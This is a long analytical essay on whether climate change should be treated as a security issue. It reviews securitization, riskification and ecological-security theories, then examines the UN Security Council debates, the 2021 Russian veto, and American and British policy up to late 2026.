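In the early versions of the theory, the consequences of using the word "security" look almost automatic. Balzacq (2011), in *Securitization Theory*, calls this the "philosophical" view. It treats securitization like a marriage ceremony, which takes effect when the right person says the right words. He prefers a "sociological" view, in which a speaker has to persuade particular listeners, using metaphors, emotions and sometimes lies, and the listeners' own power affects the result. Security problems can also grow out of routine practices without anyone planning them.

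If speakers must persuade their audience, the audience can bargain over what it accepts, as Congress did with Paulson's plan. Calling an issue a security matter may therefore lead to different results in different settings.

Maria Julia Trombetta applied this possibility to the environment. In *Environmental security and climate change* (2008), she argued that the usual warning about securitization overlooks what happens to security when new issues enter it. In *Rethinking the securitization of the environment* (2010), a chapter in Balzacq's book, she examined both those who think the term "environmental security" will promote action and those who fear its consequences. Both tend to assume they already know how security works. She asked whether security practices are fixed or whether unfamiliar issues can transform them.

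Trombetta argued that environmental issues were already transforming security practices. An army can deter an invader or fight him when he arrives, but nobody can deter a rising sea, and much of the damage is beyond repair by the time it becomes an emergency. A government that takes such a danger seriously therefore has to act early. It can borrow methods from environmental policy that do not require an enemy, such as monitoring and the precautionary principle, which allows action against serious harm before the proof is complete. Trombetta thought that this logic of prevention and management was gaining ground against the logic of emergency and giving security officials new roles.

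Deudney saw the poor fit between military institutions and environmental harm as a reason to keep the two apart, but Trombetta argues that it forces security to change.

Trombetta also described what the old kind of securitization would have looked like if governments had applied it to climate change. According to Oels, her examples included Security Council resolutions imposing emission targets, military action against polluting factories, and surveillance of each person's emissions. None of this had happened by 2012. In a later handbook chapter, *Climate change and the transformation of security*, Trombetta again noted that the exceptional measures had not been taken. Their absence fits her view that security had changed, but it also fits the simpler view that governments had talked about security and then done nothing unusual.

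Trombetta therefore needed a different standard of success. Oels quotes her as counting securitization successful if it brought about measures that "probably would not otherwise have been undertaken", whether or not they were exceptional. Her main example was the European Union's 2007 energy plan, which aimed to raise the renewable share of energy to 20 per cent and improve efficiency, and called for a common external energy policy.

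The plan is evidence of action, but it is hard to say how much of it came from concern about climate security. The Union had already adopted targets for renewable electricity in 2001. In January 2006, Russia cut off gas to Ukraine, and supplies to several EU countries fell. Oels reports that even Trombetta attributed the plan to a merging of concerns about climate and energy supply. A supplier that might turn off the gas is a fairly traditional kind of threat, so some of the plan's success may be due to the confrontational kind of security that she thought was losing ground.

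Trombetta's standard also requires a comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country begins to call floods a security threat and raises its yearly spending on flood defences from 100 to 130, while a similar neighbour that never uses the phrase raises its spending from 100 to 125. The label would then seem to explain about 5 of the extra 30, and even those 5 would show only that it had increased spending. To show that security practice had changed, she would need to find, for example, a defence ministry that once judged its success by how many rescue helicopters it had and now judges it by how many homes are out of reach of a flood.

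### Corry's distinction between threats and risks

In a 2012 article in *Millennium*, Olaf Corry called this preventive way of governing "riskification". In his terms, a threat is a direct cause of harm, such as an approaching missile, while a risk is a condition that makes harm possible, such as a town's location on a flood plain. A government can hope to defeat a threat, but it can usually only manage a risk, and that work may never end. The last row of the table adds an invented example.

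| | Securitization | Riskification |
|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | A direct cause of harm | Conditions that make harm possible |
| What the speaker calls for | Defence against the threat | Better management and more resilience |
| What the audience accepts | Exceptional measures | Lasting precautions with a margin of safety |
| Example | A navy turns back boats carrying people from flooded land | A building code keeps new houses off the flood plain |

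Corry's distinction helps explain why scholars who looked for emergency measures on climate change found so few. Governments often acted slowly and through legislation. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 set a binding target for 2050, required a series of five-year carbon budgets and created an independent committee to check progress. Parliament passed it through its normal procedures. The act fits Corry's description well, though it doesn't show that security institutions had changed, because other departments handled most of the work.

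Preventive policies can also be confrontational. After September 2001 the American government used the possibility of future attacks to justify detaining people and invading Iraq. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly said that if there was a one per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were a certainty. This reasoning applies a kind of precautionary principle to an enemy. To answer Deudney, then, security policy would have to shift from emergency to prevention and also avoid treating any group of people as the danger.

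Riskification also has no natural end. A state of emergency should stop when the danger passes, and citizens can demand an end date. Risk managers can always find another risk, and voters may find their calculations harder to question than a minister's speech. Wæver's concern about democracy therefore still applies when governments talk about risk instead of survival.

A historian could test whether riskification had taken place by looking at the years after public alarm faded. Governments had changed how they worked if the rules, staff and safety margins were still there. They had mostly just changed their vocabulary if the word "risk" filled the strategy papers while the budget still paid mainly for responding to disasters.

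### Climatization of the security field

Oels thought that researchers had paid too much attention to presidents' speeches, which are easy to find, and too little to the routine work of soldiers, police officers, border guards and intelligence analysts, which may matter more. She took this approach from the Paris School, a group of scholars around Didier Bigo who study how such professionals turn an issue into a security problem by the way they handle it. On this view, what others had called the failed securitization of climate change was better described as the "climatization" of the security field.

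Climatization works in two directions. Security professionals apply familiar tools, such as scenario planning and early warning, to climate change. Climate specialists bring their own practices, including climate modelling and adaptation, into security work. Trombetta's argument depends on the second direction, since the first could happen without changing how security officials think. Oels is neutral about the process as a whole and says its value depends on the results.

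On defence, Oels cites Michael Brzoska's review of 24 national security strategies. Two thirds mentioned climate change as a threat, but only those of the United States, Russia, Finland and Britain treated it as a major threat that could set off violent conflict. The usual recommendation was better disaster management. This is mild evidence against the fear that the security label would make governments prepare for climate wars, though it comes from documents, which governments can write without changing much else.

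Some of her other evidence points to a change in vocabulary alone. She reports an argument by the researcher Wagner that European security officials had long wanted more satellites and transport capacity, and now asked for them in the name of climate change. If they would have bought the same equipment anyway, only their justification had changed.

Migration is the most troubling case. Environmental groups warned of millions of "climate refugees" to persuade rich countries to cut emissions. According to research by Karen McNamara and Chris Gibson, which Oels cites, the warnings drew attention away from cutting emissions and towards border control. Migration experts also thought the warnings were misleading, because very poor people can rarely afford to travel far. Deudney had expected the language of national security to turn people's attention to foreigners, and in this case environmentalists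 helped to bring that about.

Oels also worried about the maps and indexes that aid agencies use to find people who are vulnerable to climate change. Security officials can use the same information to mark those people as a possible source of migration or unrest. A study the Pentagon commissioned in 2003 had already proposed ranking countries this way. Development money might then go to places that frighten donors and bypass others that need it as much. But adaptation funds could also help people stay safely where they are or, if they cannot, move within their own country.

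Much of this was about what might happen, and Oels admits that the changes were "still in their infancy and empirically hard to detect". Firmer evidence would have to come from hiring, budgets and orders. If a border agency hired drought specialists and then helped farmers keep their herds alive, climate practice would have entered the security field. But if the agency used the specialists' forecasts to decide where to send patrol boats, security practice would have shaped how climate expertise was used.

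### What happened to human security

The United Nations Development Programme had already tried to redefine security in 1994, when it proposed the idea of human security, which takes the individual person as its referent object and covers hunger and disease as well as violence. Supporters hoped that a government that saw climate change as a matter of human security would respond with sustainable development rather than military force.

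The idea of human security spread widely, but its meaning shifted as governments adopted it. Oels relies on a history by Mark Duffield and Nicholas Waddell, who found that after September 2001 the emphasis moved towards protecting the populations of rich countries. The insecurity of people elsewhere mattered mainly when it might spread. Some governments also used human security to justify military intervention, with results that Oels thinks could be as violent and undemocratic as anything the Copenhagen School feared.

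This history supports part of Trombetta's case, because if officials could change the meaning of human security within a decade, security has no fixed logic. But the change went against the reformers' wishes, because defence and interior ministries had far more money and staff than the people who had proposed the new meaning. Trombetta's reply therefore shows that reform is possible, but gives little reason to expect that environmentalists will control the direction of change.

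### Ecological security

Matt McDonald, an Australian scholar, wanted to change the referent object. How people understand security has practical consequences, according to an article on E-International Relations, because it determines whose security matters, what threatens it, who should provide it and how. A government that sees climate change as a danger to the nation may build sea walls and prepare its army for conflict, but it has less reason to cut emissions if most of the benefit would go to foreigners.

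McDonald (2018), in *Climate change and security*, proposed "ecological security", an idea he developed in his 2021 book *Ecological Security*. In his view, security policy should protect the resilience of ecosystems, roughly their ability to keep functioning under stress. He gives special weight to those he considers most vulnerable, namely people in poor countries, future generations and other living things. Stronger borders can't protect any of them, so the most important security policy would be to cut greenhouse gas emissions.

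Ecological security answers Deudney more thoroughly than the proposals of the 1980s did. It has no foreign enemy, and it gives a government no reason to measure its gains against a rival's. But ecosystems always change, and resilience is not always good. A lake choked with algae can be resilient enough to stay that way for years after farmers stop polluting it. Someone therefore has to decide which ecosystems deserve protection, and in which condition.

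McDonald's concern for the vulnerable helps with that choice, but it doesn't settle every conflict. A dam may bring electricity to poor villages and reduce coal use while destroying a river's fisheries. Forests and unborn children can't contradict officials who claim to speak for them, so making them the referent object again raises Wæver's question about who gets the special right.

McDonald acknowledged that it would be hard for such ideas to influence real political communities. Buzan and Wæver had similar doubts about any referent object as large as humanity, although they later studied such cases under the name macrosecuritization. The best evidence of change would be a sacrifice made as part of security policy, such as a defence ministry giving up a useful training area to save a wetland, or a cabinet accepting higher costs at home mainly to protect people abroad. Such a sacrifice would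 show that ecological security exists to some extent in practice. The Pentagon did roughly the opposite when it sought its exemptions from wildlife laws.

### When securitization may be right

Floyd would judge each case of securitization by its reasons and consequences, and she rejects the idea that it is generally good or bad. In E-International Relations' *Climate Change, Environmental Security Studies and the Morality of Climate Security*, she sets three conditions that must all hold. There must be a real threat to something's survival, whether or not anyone has noticed it. The thing under threat must deserve protection because it contributes to human wellbeing. The response must be appropriate, meaning that it is proportionate to the aggressor's capabilities and that those who call for it are sincere.

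The first condition is a deliberate break with Wæver, who wanted to study how people construct threats without judging which ones are real. Floyd needs that judgement to tell a justified alarm from a false one. Applying her test in the early 2010s, she thought climate change did not yet threaten the survival of Western countries and that they would not be justified in securitizing it. She allowed that the answer might differ for low-lying islands such as Tuvalu, and that rich countries might cross the threshold soon.

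Floyd's conditions don't fit a slow danger well. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and she describes how melting ice could darken the earth's surface and cause further warming. By the time climate change plainly threatens a country's survival, it may be too late to stop it. She could answer that ordinary laws can deal with the danger earlier and that only exceptional measures have to wait. That is reasonable if ordinary politics works, but if it fails, exceptional measures will become permissible only when they can achieve the least.

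The reference to an aggressor's capabilities is also odd for a problem that has no aggressor. It shows how easily the assumptions of war survive even in the work of people who want to use the concept more carefully. In *The Morality of Security* (2019), Floyd developed her conditions into a much fuller theory modeled on just war theory, adding rules about how governments should carry out a securitization and when they must end it.

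Stefan Elbe made a similar assessment of framing HIV/AIDS as a security issue. Oels reports that he judged the extra attention and money for education, testing and treatment to have considerably outweighed the harm from stigma and exclusion. This is an important counterexample to a general rule against securitization. But money for treatment also had strong humanitarian support, so it is uncertain how much of the benefit came from calling the disease a security threat.

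Floyd's position depends more on evidence about results than on evidence of a new kind of security. For each case, a researcher would ask whether the measures helped the people or places that politicians had named, whether a less drastic policy would have done as well, and whether the special powers ended when the danger did. Her study of the Clinton programme shows why the first question matters, since the armed forces seem to have gained more from the programme than the environment did. A government could satisfy all her conditions with traditional emergency powers, so her argument is compatible with Trombetta's but does not depend on it.

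### Is it security in name only?

If security no longer involves enemies or emergencies, it may be no different from ordinary good government. Wæver distinguished the everyday meaning of security, being safe, from the tradition of national security, which involves sovereignty and special rights. He thought that people who start from the everyday meaning are talking about something other than national security. On his view, a ministry that manages flood risk does useful work, but calling that work security adds only prestige that comes from war.

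If reformers treat prevention and resilience as enough to make a policy a security policy, then building sewers and vaccinating people are security policies too, and the concept becomes as empty as Wæver thought Galtung's was. Any priority and money the label still brings may come from listeners associating it with enemies and emergencies, in which case the old logic of security remains.

Reformers can correctly point out that the word "security" has never required an enemy. The dictionary definitions in *Meaning of security* include both not being exposed to danger and feeling free from anxiety. But this adds little to their case, because Wæver had already accepted that the everyday meaning is broader.

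They have a better answer in the practice of national security, much of which is routine and preventive even when there is an enemy. Engineers maintain radar stations, and officials keep stocks of fuel. The Paris School's research on police and border guards shows that little of their work consists of dramatic, exceptional measures. A definition based on emergencies therefore leaves out much of what security institutions already do. According to Floyd, Wæver later observed that people who call climate change a security issue mostly want a binding treaty, which belongs to normal politics, and that this could threaten the logic of his theory.

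Reformers can also keep the concept from becoming empty by retaining Wæver's test of survival and dropping the requirement of emergency measures. A danger would then count as a security problem if it could destroy a political community or its ability to govern itself, whether or not anyone intends the harm. Sea-level rise in Tuvalu would qualify, and so might severe climate change elsewhere, but a leaking sewer would not. Reformers would have to give up much of their original list, including acid rain and, in most countries, soil erosion.

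The Netherlands shows that such a security practice can exist. Much of the country lies below sea level, and a storm in 1953 killed more than 1,800 people there. The government responded by building dams and dikes for decades. Engineers designed the defences along the most crowded stretch of coast to withstand a storm expected about once in 10,000 years. Elected water boards, some of medieval origin, levy their own taxes to maintain the dikes. The Dutch word for what they provide, *veiligheid*, means both safety and security.

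Dutch flood defence passes the test of survival, and it has kept its funding through long periods without a disaster. It has no enemy and needs no permanent state of emergency. This is strong evidence against the claim that such a policy could only be security in name. It gives less support to the hope that calling a problem a security issue will create a similar practice. The water boards came centuries before the debate about environmental security, and the great building programme followed a catastrophe. The people who pay for the dikes also live behind them, whereas people who pay to cut carbon dioxide emissions will mostly be protecting others.

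## Climate change as a security issue in practice, 2007–2026

On 17 April 2007 Margaret Beckett, the British foreign secretary, chaired the UN Security Council's first debate on climate change. The Council can impose sanctions and authorise wars, though any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. It is therefore an obvious place to check whether calling climate change a security issue gives anyone the special powers that Ole Wæver warned about.

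### Who objected in 2007

Beckett said that climate change was a matter of "our collective security in a fragile and increasingly interdependent world", not of narrow national security. More than fifty delegations spoke. The United Nations' summary of the debate, *Security Council Holds First-Ever Debate on Impact of Climate Change* (2007), already contains most of the positions governments hold today.

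China's representative argued that the Council lacked the expertise to deal with climate change and was the wrong place to make decisions that most countries would have to accept. Pakistan, speaking for China and the Group of 77 (a large bloc of developing countries), complained that the Council was exceeding its powers. The UN Charter assigns economic and social questions to larger bodies, above all the General Assembly, where every country has a vote. In a letter before the debate, the Group of 77 and China (2007) had objected to the Council's "ever-increasing encroachment" on these bodies.

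Deudney's objection was somewhat different, because he had worried about what armies and nationalism would do to environmental policy, while these governments worried about which countries would set that policy.

The sides didn't divide neatly into rich and poor. Papua New Guinea's representative, speaking for the Pacific island countries, said that climate change threatened small islands as much as guns and bombs threatened large nations. He wanted the Council to keep the subject under review but did not expect it to join the negotiations on the climate treaty. The Republic of the Congo's representative similarly said that the Council should raise the alarm and other bodies should work out what to do.

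The Council then moved slowly. In 2011 it acknowledged only "possible" effects that "may, in the long run, aggravate" existing threats. An article on ReliefWeb cites this wording as a sign of how narrowly members recognised the link. Members agreed more easily about particular places, and mentioned climate in resolutions on the Lake Chad Basin, Mali and Darfur. A statement about one region is easier to check and doesn't commit members to a view about other regions.

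Germany drafted a general resolution in 2020 but never put it to a vote because China, Russia and the United States opposed it. According to The Wire, an Indian news site, the Trump administration opposed it most strongly.

### The veto of December 2021

Ireland and Niger tried again on 13 December 2021 with a draft that would have required the Secretary-General to build climate risks into the UN's conflict-prevention strategies and report back within about two years. It would have given the Council no control over any country's emissions. International Crisis Group, which studies how to prevent wars, called the draft relatively modest. It was also narrower than Germany's, according to *Russia’s ‘nyet’ does not mean climate security is off the Security Council*, a commentary from the Norwegian research institute NUPI.

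Twelve members voted for the draft, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. Nine votes are normally enough, but Russia vetoed it.

The Russian ambassador objected to a "generic, automatic connection" between climate and security, according to The Independent's *Russia vetoes first-of-its-kind UN resolution linking climate change with security*. He thought making that connection would distract the Security Council from the real causes of particular wars. Research on civil war partly supports him, since it gives poverty and weak government more weight than climate. But planners can account for climate as a secondary cause without mistaking it for the main one.

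He also pointed out that although 113 countries had co-sponsored the draft, 80 had not. That count is misleading, because the 80 included Kenya, which voted in favour. Kenya's ambassador said he had declined to co-sponsor because passing the text without broad agreement carried "profound risks". At the climate talks in Glasgow a month earlier, he said, rich countries had gone back on some commitments and African states had reluctantly accepted it. Some of the governments that supported this were now the resolution's keenest backers. His remarks, in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*, show that a country could vote in favour despite considerable suspicion.

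India made the fullest case against linking climate change to security. Tirumurti (2021), in *Action on Draft resolution on Security in the Context of Climate Change*, asked what countries could do under the resolution that they could not already do under the UN climate convention. The only thing he could think of was making decisions without most developing countries. He said that many Security Council members were among the largest historical emitters, and that a few states would be left free to act as they chose. Rich countries had provided far less money than they had promised, and he wanted $1 trillion from them.

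The draft gave no one unrestricted authority, so India was really objecting to what might come next. Its fear had a precedent. Within three weeks of the attacks of September 2001, the Council ordered every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism, without waiting for a treaty. That precedent is relevant even though India also had an interest in keeping climate change in a forum where it can block decisions and ask for money.

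China's ambassador spoke of the need to avoid the "securitization" of climate issues. Wæver's term, which came from a Danish theory of language, had reached the Security Council in 26 years. The ambassador was concerned that the resolution might give rich countries new excuses to shirk their responsibilities.

The Quincy Institute's *Climate Change Resolution Fails to Pass UN Security Council* (2022) found some of these objections valid, including the risk that a climate mandate might one day enable coercive intervention. The institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, advised Washington and its European partners to stop trying to make climate change a security issue and to look for piecemeal steps instead. This advice is sensible given how the Council votes. China, India and Russia also emit roughly two fifths of the world's carbon dioxide, so a resolution that alienates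 all three won't do much for the climate.

### After the veto

The piecemeal approach achieved more than the veto might suggest. Moe (2024) observes in *From silos to synergies* that the Council still had no climate security resolution or dedicated budget, but the work had advanced through networks in UN missions and regional bodies. The mission in Somalia had received the UN's first climate security adviser in 2020. Under President Biden, the United States joined a group of Council members in pledging to take up climate and security during their terms. By the beginning of 2026, climate featured in the work of 11 missions, according to the Danish Institute for International Studies' *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council* (2026).

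China had also softened its position. The Danish researchers found it more willing to acknowledge climate risks when African governments raised them. At a Council meeting on 6 November 2025, China's delegate described how climate disasters had worsened instability in the Sahel and Central Africa, and suggested that the Council consider such links case by case, in conflicts already on its agenda.

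By then the United States had changed sides again. Its delegate said his government wanted to take the UN "back to basics". He complained that one permanent member, which he did not name, produced more than 26 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases and undercut its competitors. He also defended President Trump's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty of 2015, on the grounds that it burdened some countries and excused much larger ones. These remarks, recorded in the United Nations' *Highlighting Rapidly Growing Links between Climate and Conflict*, are a clear case of the thinking Deudney feared, in which a government blames a foreign rival and judges an environmental agreement by its relative gains. But the government that made them rejects the security framing of climate change, so the framing can't have caused them.

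The Danish brief treats American opposition as a bigger obstacle than Russian or Chinese opposition, partly because it comes with funding cuts. The brief recommends that, in some settings, supporters speak of floods, droughts and hunger instead of "climate change". A mission can move a camp off a flood plain without mentioning carbon dioxide, but talking only about floods puts no pressure on the countries that burn coal.

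### The United States

Security language has occasionally won Republican votes for climate work. In 2017 the House of Representatives voted on whether to delete a passage in a defence bill that called climate change a direct threat to national security and required the Pentagon to identify the bases most at risk. Forty-six Republicans voted with the Democrats to keep it, and President Trump signed the bill in December. In October 2018 a hurricane wrecked much of Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida, which cost billions of dollars to rebuild.

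Biden's 2022 security strategy went much further and described climate change as potentially existential for all nations. The next administration dropped almost all of this. In March 2025 the new defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote online that his department "does not do climate change crap". He ordered officials to remove climate from plans and mission statements, and the department cancelled research on climate and on migration. His order still allowed the armed forces to assess the effects of weather and make their bases more resilient, so the Pentagon kept the work that protected its own property, as it had after the Clinton years.

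The intelligence agencies made a similar change. Their annual report to Congress regularly discussed climate change until the 2025 edition, which left it out. The contents list of the next edition, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), also has no heading for climate, though it has headings for the Arctic, migration, quantum computing and AI. According to its introduction, the report covers the most direct and serious threats, mainly over the next year. The editions of the Biden years had the same focus and still covered climate, so that focus does not by itself explain the omission of a slow danger.

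The foreword cautions against thinking that "every problem in the world directly threatens us". Richard Ullman held much the same view in 1995, and Marc Levy would probably have approved. But the Trump administration's purpose differed from Deudney's. Deudney wanted to keep the environment out of national security so that other institutions could protect it properly, while the administration was cutting climate work in those institutions too.

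The report's treatment of migration is more troubling. It lists migration among its top concerns and attributes the fall in arrivals to tougher enforcement, but acknowledges that the underlying causes are largely unchanged. If drought drives some of these migrants from their farms, the report still treats them as a threat but has dropped one of the reasons they move.

Despite Drezner's observation that Washington rarely drops a national security issue, climate change came off the list within months of an election.

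### Britain

Britain has moved the other way. In June 2026 the government announced a taskforce on climate and security, which Brown and Brubaker (2026), in *Climate Security*, describe as a joint venture of the climate and defence ministries. Its members include a retired general, the president of International Crisis Group and the science director of the National Trust, a conservation charity. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *World-first taskforce to protect communities from climate change*, it will identify the most serious risks from climate change and the loss of nature and make independent recommendations. The listed dangers include failing supply chains and financial instability as well as migration.

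Ed Miliband, who had become foreign secretary after running the energy department, took the message to New York in September. He said in *What climate security means now* (2026) that climate breakdown should concern "the generals, not just the green campaigners". His proposals were fairly unmilitary. He wanted climate included in threat assessments and contingency plans, better early warning, and insurance against disasters. He still considered limiting warming the most important step.

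On 12 November 2026, Miliband told ministers at COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, that to be "completely honest" he saw the security framing partly as a way to build a wider coalition for climate action (*Foreign Secretary speech on climate security at COP31*, 2026). Politicians seldom describe their own securitizing moves so frankly. Miliband also announced that Britain's special representative for climate security would be Madeleine Alessandri, a former chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which gives British ministers their main intelligence assessments.

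Miliband also said that people in the countries with the most severe crises receive $2 a head in climate finance, compared with $162 elsewhere. The head of the UN Environment Programme had given the Council the same figures a year earlier and explained that they cover 2014 to 2021. They may be out of date, but the gap of 81 to 1 is so wide that it would still be large if the figures were well off. Britain itself had chosen to take money from the kind of security that Miliband was now recommending. In February 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced that he would cut foreign aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income to pay for higher defence spending.

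In *Is Andy Burnham serious about climate security?*, the policy researcher Mosello urges Burnham, prime minister since the summer, not to see climate "through the lens of traditional security thinking". Her three tests are whether Britain helps vulnerable countries adapt, whether it reduces its own dependence on fossil fuels, and whether it uses climate security to rebuild its influence while the United States steps back. The third may be a good way to interest a prime minister, but it is close to the traditional thinking she warns against.

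The security framing has so far added an envoy and an advisory group, while the emission cuts still come from ordinary law. Miliband boasted of a legal limit that would reduce British emissions by 87 per cent by 2040. Parliament set that limit under the Climate Change Act, which passed its final Commons vote in 2008 by 463 to 3.

### Why terrorism was different

Matt McDonald, the Australian scholar who proposed ecological security, has compared how the American, British and Australian governments treated terrorism and climate change in the years after September 2001. In both cases nobody could say exactly when or where the harm would come, and officials talked about prevention and precaution. Yet terrorism led to two invasions, new surveillance powers and detention without trial. Climate change received a brief mention in the American security strategy of 2002 and none in the main British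 and Australian defence papers of 2003.

Part of McDonald's explanation is consistent with Deudney's argument. Terrorists attack suddenly and on purpose, and their attacks challenge the state's claim to control violence on its own territory. The harm from a warmer climate is slower and more diffuse, and scientists could not say for certain that warming had caused any particular flood. Governments also believed that they already had the tools to fight terrorism and could use them without anyone's permission, whereas no country can stop climate change alone.

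McDonald also considers the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that Americans expected large benefits soon, at an acceptable cost, from aggressive action against terrorists but not from cutting emissions. McDonald accepts that costs mattered but thinks Sunstein says too little about the politicians who described them. George W. Bush and John Howard, the Australian prime minister, rejected the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, as too expensive, and then fought long and costly wars. McDonald concludes that the leaders' ideology mattered most because it influenced how they judged everything else.

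This explanation is convincing for Bush and Howard, but later events count against it as a general one. All three countries have since had leaders who called climate change a grave security problem, yet McDonald himself finds that none had taken anything like an emergency measure by 2024. His examples of such measures include a worldwide ban on fossil fuels, sanctions on heavy emitters and a new institution able to enforce climate promises. If ideology were the main obstacle, leaders who believed in the danger should have tried at least one of these, but they passed subsidies and targets instead. Ideology seems to explain how much ordinary climate policy a country gets, while the lack of emergency measures probably has more to do with their cost and the need for other countries to join in.

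The 2020 pandemic helps separate the possible causes, because it shows that governments can use emergency powers without an enemy. A virus has no intentions, yet governments closed borders and confined people to their homes within weeks. Like terrorism, Covid was a fast-moving threat, and each government could impose measures against it by itself.

### When climate policy becomes the threat

Duncan McLaren and Olaf Corry, who coined the term riskification, found emergency measures elsewhere, in the treatment of people who demand climate action or flee the effects of inaction. Their 2023 paper, *Our Way of Life is not up for Negotiation!*, takes its title from a remark attributed to the first President Bush at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit. The referent object in these cases is what security scholars call "society", a group's identity and customary way of living. If that way of living depends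 on cheap petrol and frequent flights, a rapid cut in emissions can look like an attack on it.

Several examples involve protest. In the first three months of 2021, American state legislators proposed more than 30 bills to restrict protests, many with direct support from oil and gas companies. In Britain, the home secretary, Priti Patel, accused environmental protesters of "undermining our way of life and our freedoms". The Public Order Act of 2023 then made it a crime to lock oneself to an object or dig a tunnel to disrupt key infrastructure, including oil and gas sites. Some British protesters were jailed for contempt of court after defying judges' orders not to mention climate change at their trials.

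McLaren and Corry reinterpret evidence that others collected, and much of it has more than one explanation. Ministers were also reacting to Black Lives Matter protests, and a blocked motorway angers drivers whatever the protest is about. The British law also protects newspaper printing works, which the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion blockaded in 2020. This suggests that ministers were thinking about recent tactics at least as much as about fossil fuels. To show that the climate message itself provoked the response, McLaren and Corry would need to compare these protests with equally disruptive ones about something else. The contempt cases come closest to showing this, because the judges restricted what the defendants could say about their reasons.

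On migration, they cite a finding that the largest emitters spend on average 2.3 times as much on arming their borders as on climate finance. The ratio is a good guide to priorities but weaker evidence of the effect of climate security language, since governments were fortifying their borders long before they worried about climate migrants. Boris Johnson did explicitly link climate change to border security in 2021, when he warned the Security Council of "huddled masses" arriving at "our borders".

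Critics of the security framing also raise a risk for policy, though they don't predict it will happen. A government that mainly wants to preserve its citizens' way of life may prefer spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cutting emissions. Spraying might cool the planet quickly, but the carbon dioxide would remain, the oceans would go on becoming more acidic, and temperatures could jump if the spraying suddenly stopped.

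Deudney expected citizens to blame foreigners for pollution. McLaren and Corry improve on his argument by showing that politicians can also use the language of security against their own citizens who object to pollution, without admitting that pollution is a threat.

### The predictions beside the record

The table sets four of Deudney's predictions, and Trombetta's claim that unfamiliar dangers would make security policy more preventive, beside the events since 2007.

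| Prediction | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Militarised response (Deudney) | Naval patrols against migrants in the Mediterranean, partly justified by climate | No attacks on polluters. The 2021 draft concerned analysis and planning |
| Blame directed abroad (Deudney) | Johnson's warning about people arriving at the border | Miliband asked for more money for fragile states. The US blamed China while rejecting the framing |
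| Harder agreements (Deudney) | The veto, and India's complaint that the draft undermined the Glasgow consensus | Climate treaty talks reached agreements in 2015, 2022 and 2023 |
| Fading urgency (Deudney) | The American reversal of 2025 | Britain revived the subject in 2026. Climate featured in 11 UN missions |
| New preventive practice (Trombetta) | Climate advisers in UN missions, and the British taskforce | No dedicated Council budget. Hegseth undid much of the Pentagon's work |

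Deudney's fear of a militarised response has come true mainly at borders, where security officials already worked. His fear about agreements is harder to judge. The framing clearly divided the Council. But India, which voted against the draft in 2021, agreed a year later with the countries that had proposed it to set up a fund for poor countries damaged by climate change, and in 2023 they all called for a transition away from fossil fuels. Governments that disagree about climate in one forum can evidently still reach agreements in another. Military secrecy did more direct damage to an agreement in 1997, before any of these debates. According to Climate Diplomacy's *Climate Security at UNFCCC COPs*, governments cited national security to exempt military emissions from the Kyoto Protocol's reporting rules and targets.

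Deudney was right that urgency would fade, but wrong about why. He thought that a mobilised public would lose patience, but American concern about climate did not collapse in 2025; a new government had other priorities. His theory also does not easily explain lasting public concern about terrorism. McDonald reports that 24 per cent of Americans worried about becoming victims of terrorism in 2000, and that the share has stayed above 40 per cent for the past decade. Fear of an enemy can apparently last a long time. It is less clear whether a danger without an enemy can hold people's attention in the same way, and the polls McDonald cites are discouraging. Most Americans call climate change a major threat but rank it low among the problems that politicians should deal with.

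Trombetta's claim has modest support. The German climate risk assessment of 2025, which E-International Relations (2025) summarises, is a good example of what she hoped for. This official study of threats to Germany first recommends that Germany and the EU cut their own emissions quickly. Its second recommendation is to support cuts elsewhere, and the other two concern resilience at home and adaptation abroad. The Dutch defence ministry also has a new climate strategy. In the UN, the Climate Security Mechanism Joint Steering Committee (2026) calls the mechanism's joint work on peace, development and the environment feasible and effective, though this is the judgement of governments that support the mechanism and admit that resources are tightening.

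The emissions record does not strongly support either side. ABC News' *UK names a climate security envoy* (2026) reports findings from the Climate Action Tracker, an independent project that adds up national policies. In the five years after the Paris Agreement, governments lowered projected warming by about 1°C. In the next five they made no further progress, and if every country keeps its promises the world will still be about 2.6°C warmer by 2100 than before industrialisation. Security language spread most widely in the second period and plainly did not prevent the stall. But that period also included a pandemic, a war in Ukraine and Trump's return to office, so the language may have had nothing to do with the stall.

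### Framing or party politics?

The American record helps, to some extent, to separate the effect of the security framing from that of the party in power. The framing at the UN changed little between 2020 and 2025, but the American position changed twice. The Trump administration opposed Germany's draft resolution, the Biden administration voted for a similar one and condemned Russia's veto, and the second Trump administration again opposed the subject. The party in power explains these changes much better than the framing does.

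A dispute in the General Assembly also suggests that dropping the word "security" would not have won over the Trump administration. In early 2026 Vanuatu proposed a resolution based on an opinion of the International Court of Justice about states' legal duties to protect the climate. The resolution was about law, not security, and Vanuatu brought it to the forum that critics of the Security Council had always recommended. The administration still pressed other governments to oppose it, according to *United Nations* (2026), a statement by Climate Rights International, which campaigned for the resolution.

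India belonged to the bloc that objected in 2007 to the UN Security Council taking up climate change, and it kept that objection after its governing party changed in 2014. It has accepted climate targets and agreements elsewhere, and in 2021 it supported an alternative text limited to the Sahel. Its willingness to discuss climate change in other forums shows that its opposition is a response to presenting the problem as a matter for the Council.

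Two British prime ministers, the Conservative Boris Johnson and Labour's Andy Burnham, have called climate change a security issue. Johnson talked about migrants and radicalisation, while Burnham's ministers mostly talk about harvests, floods and insurance. The label is broad enough that politicians can largely choose which threats to emphasise.

The new campaign has not yet brought Miliband his wider coalition at home either. In November 2026 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, required her party's prospective candidates to promise to repeal the Climate Change Act, according to Murray's *Government debuts Climate Security Taskforce, as speculation grows over Burnham's green plans*. She had promised repeal a year earlier, so the campaign didn't cause her opposition, and two months of speeches were unlikely to reverse it.

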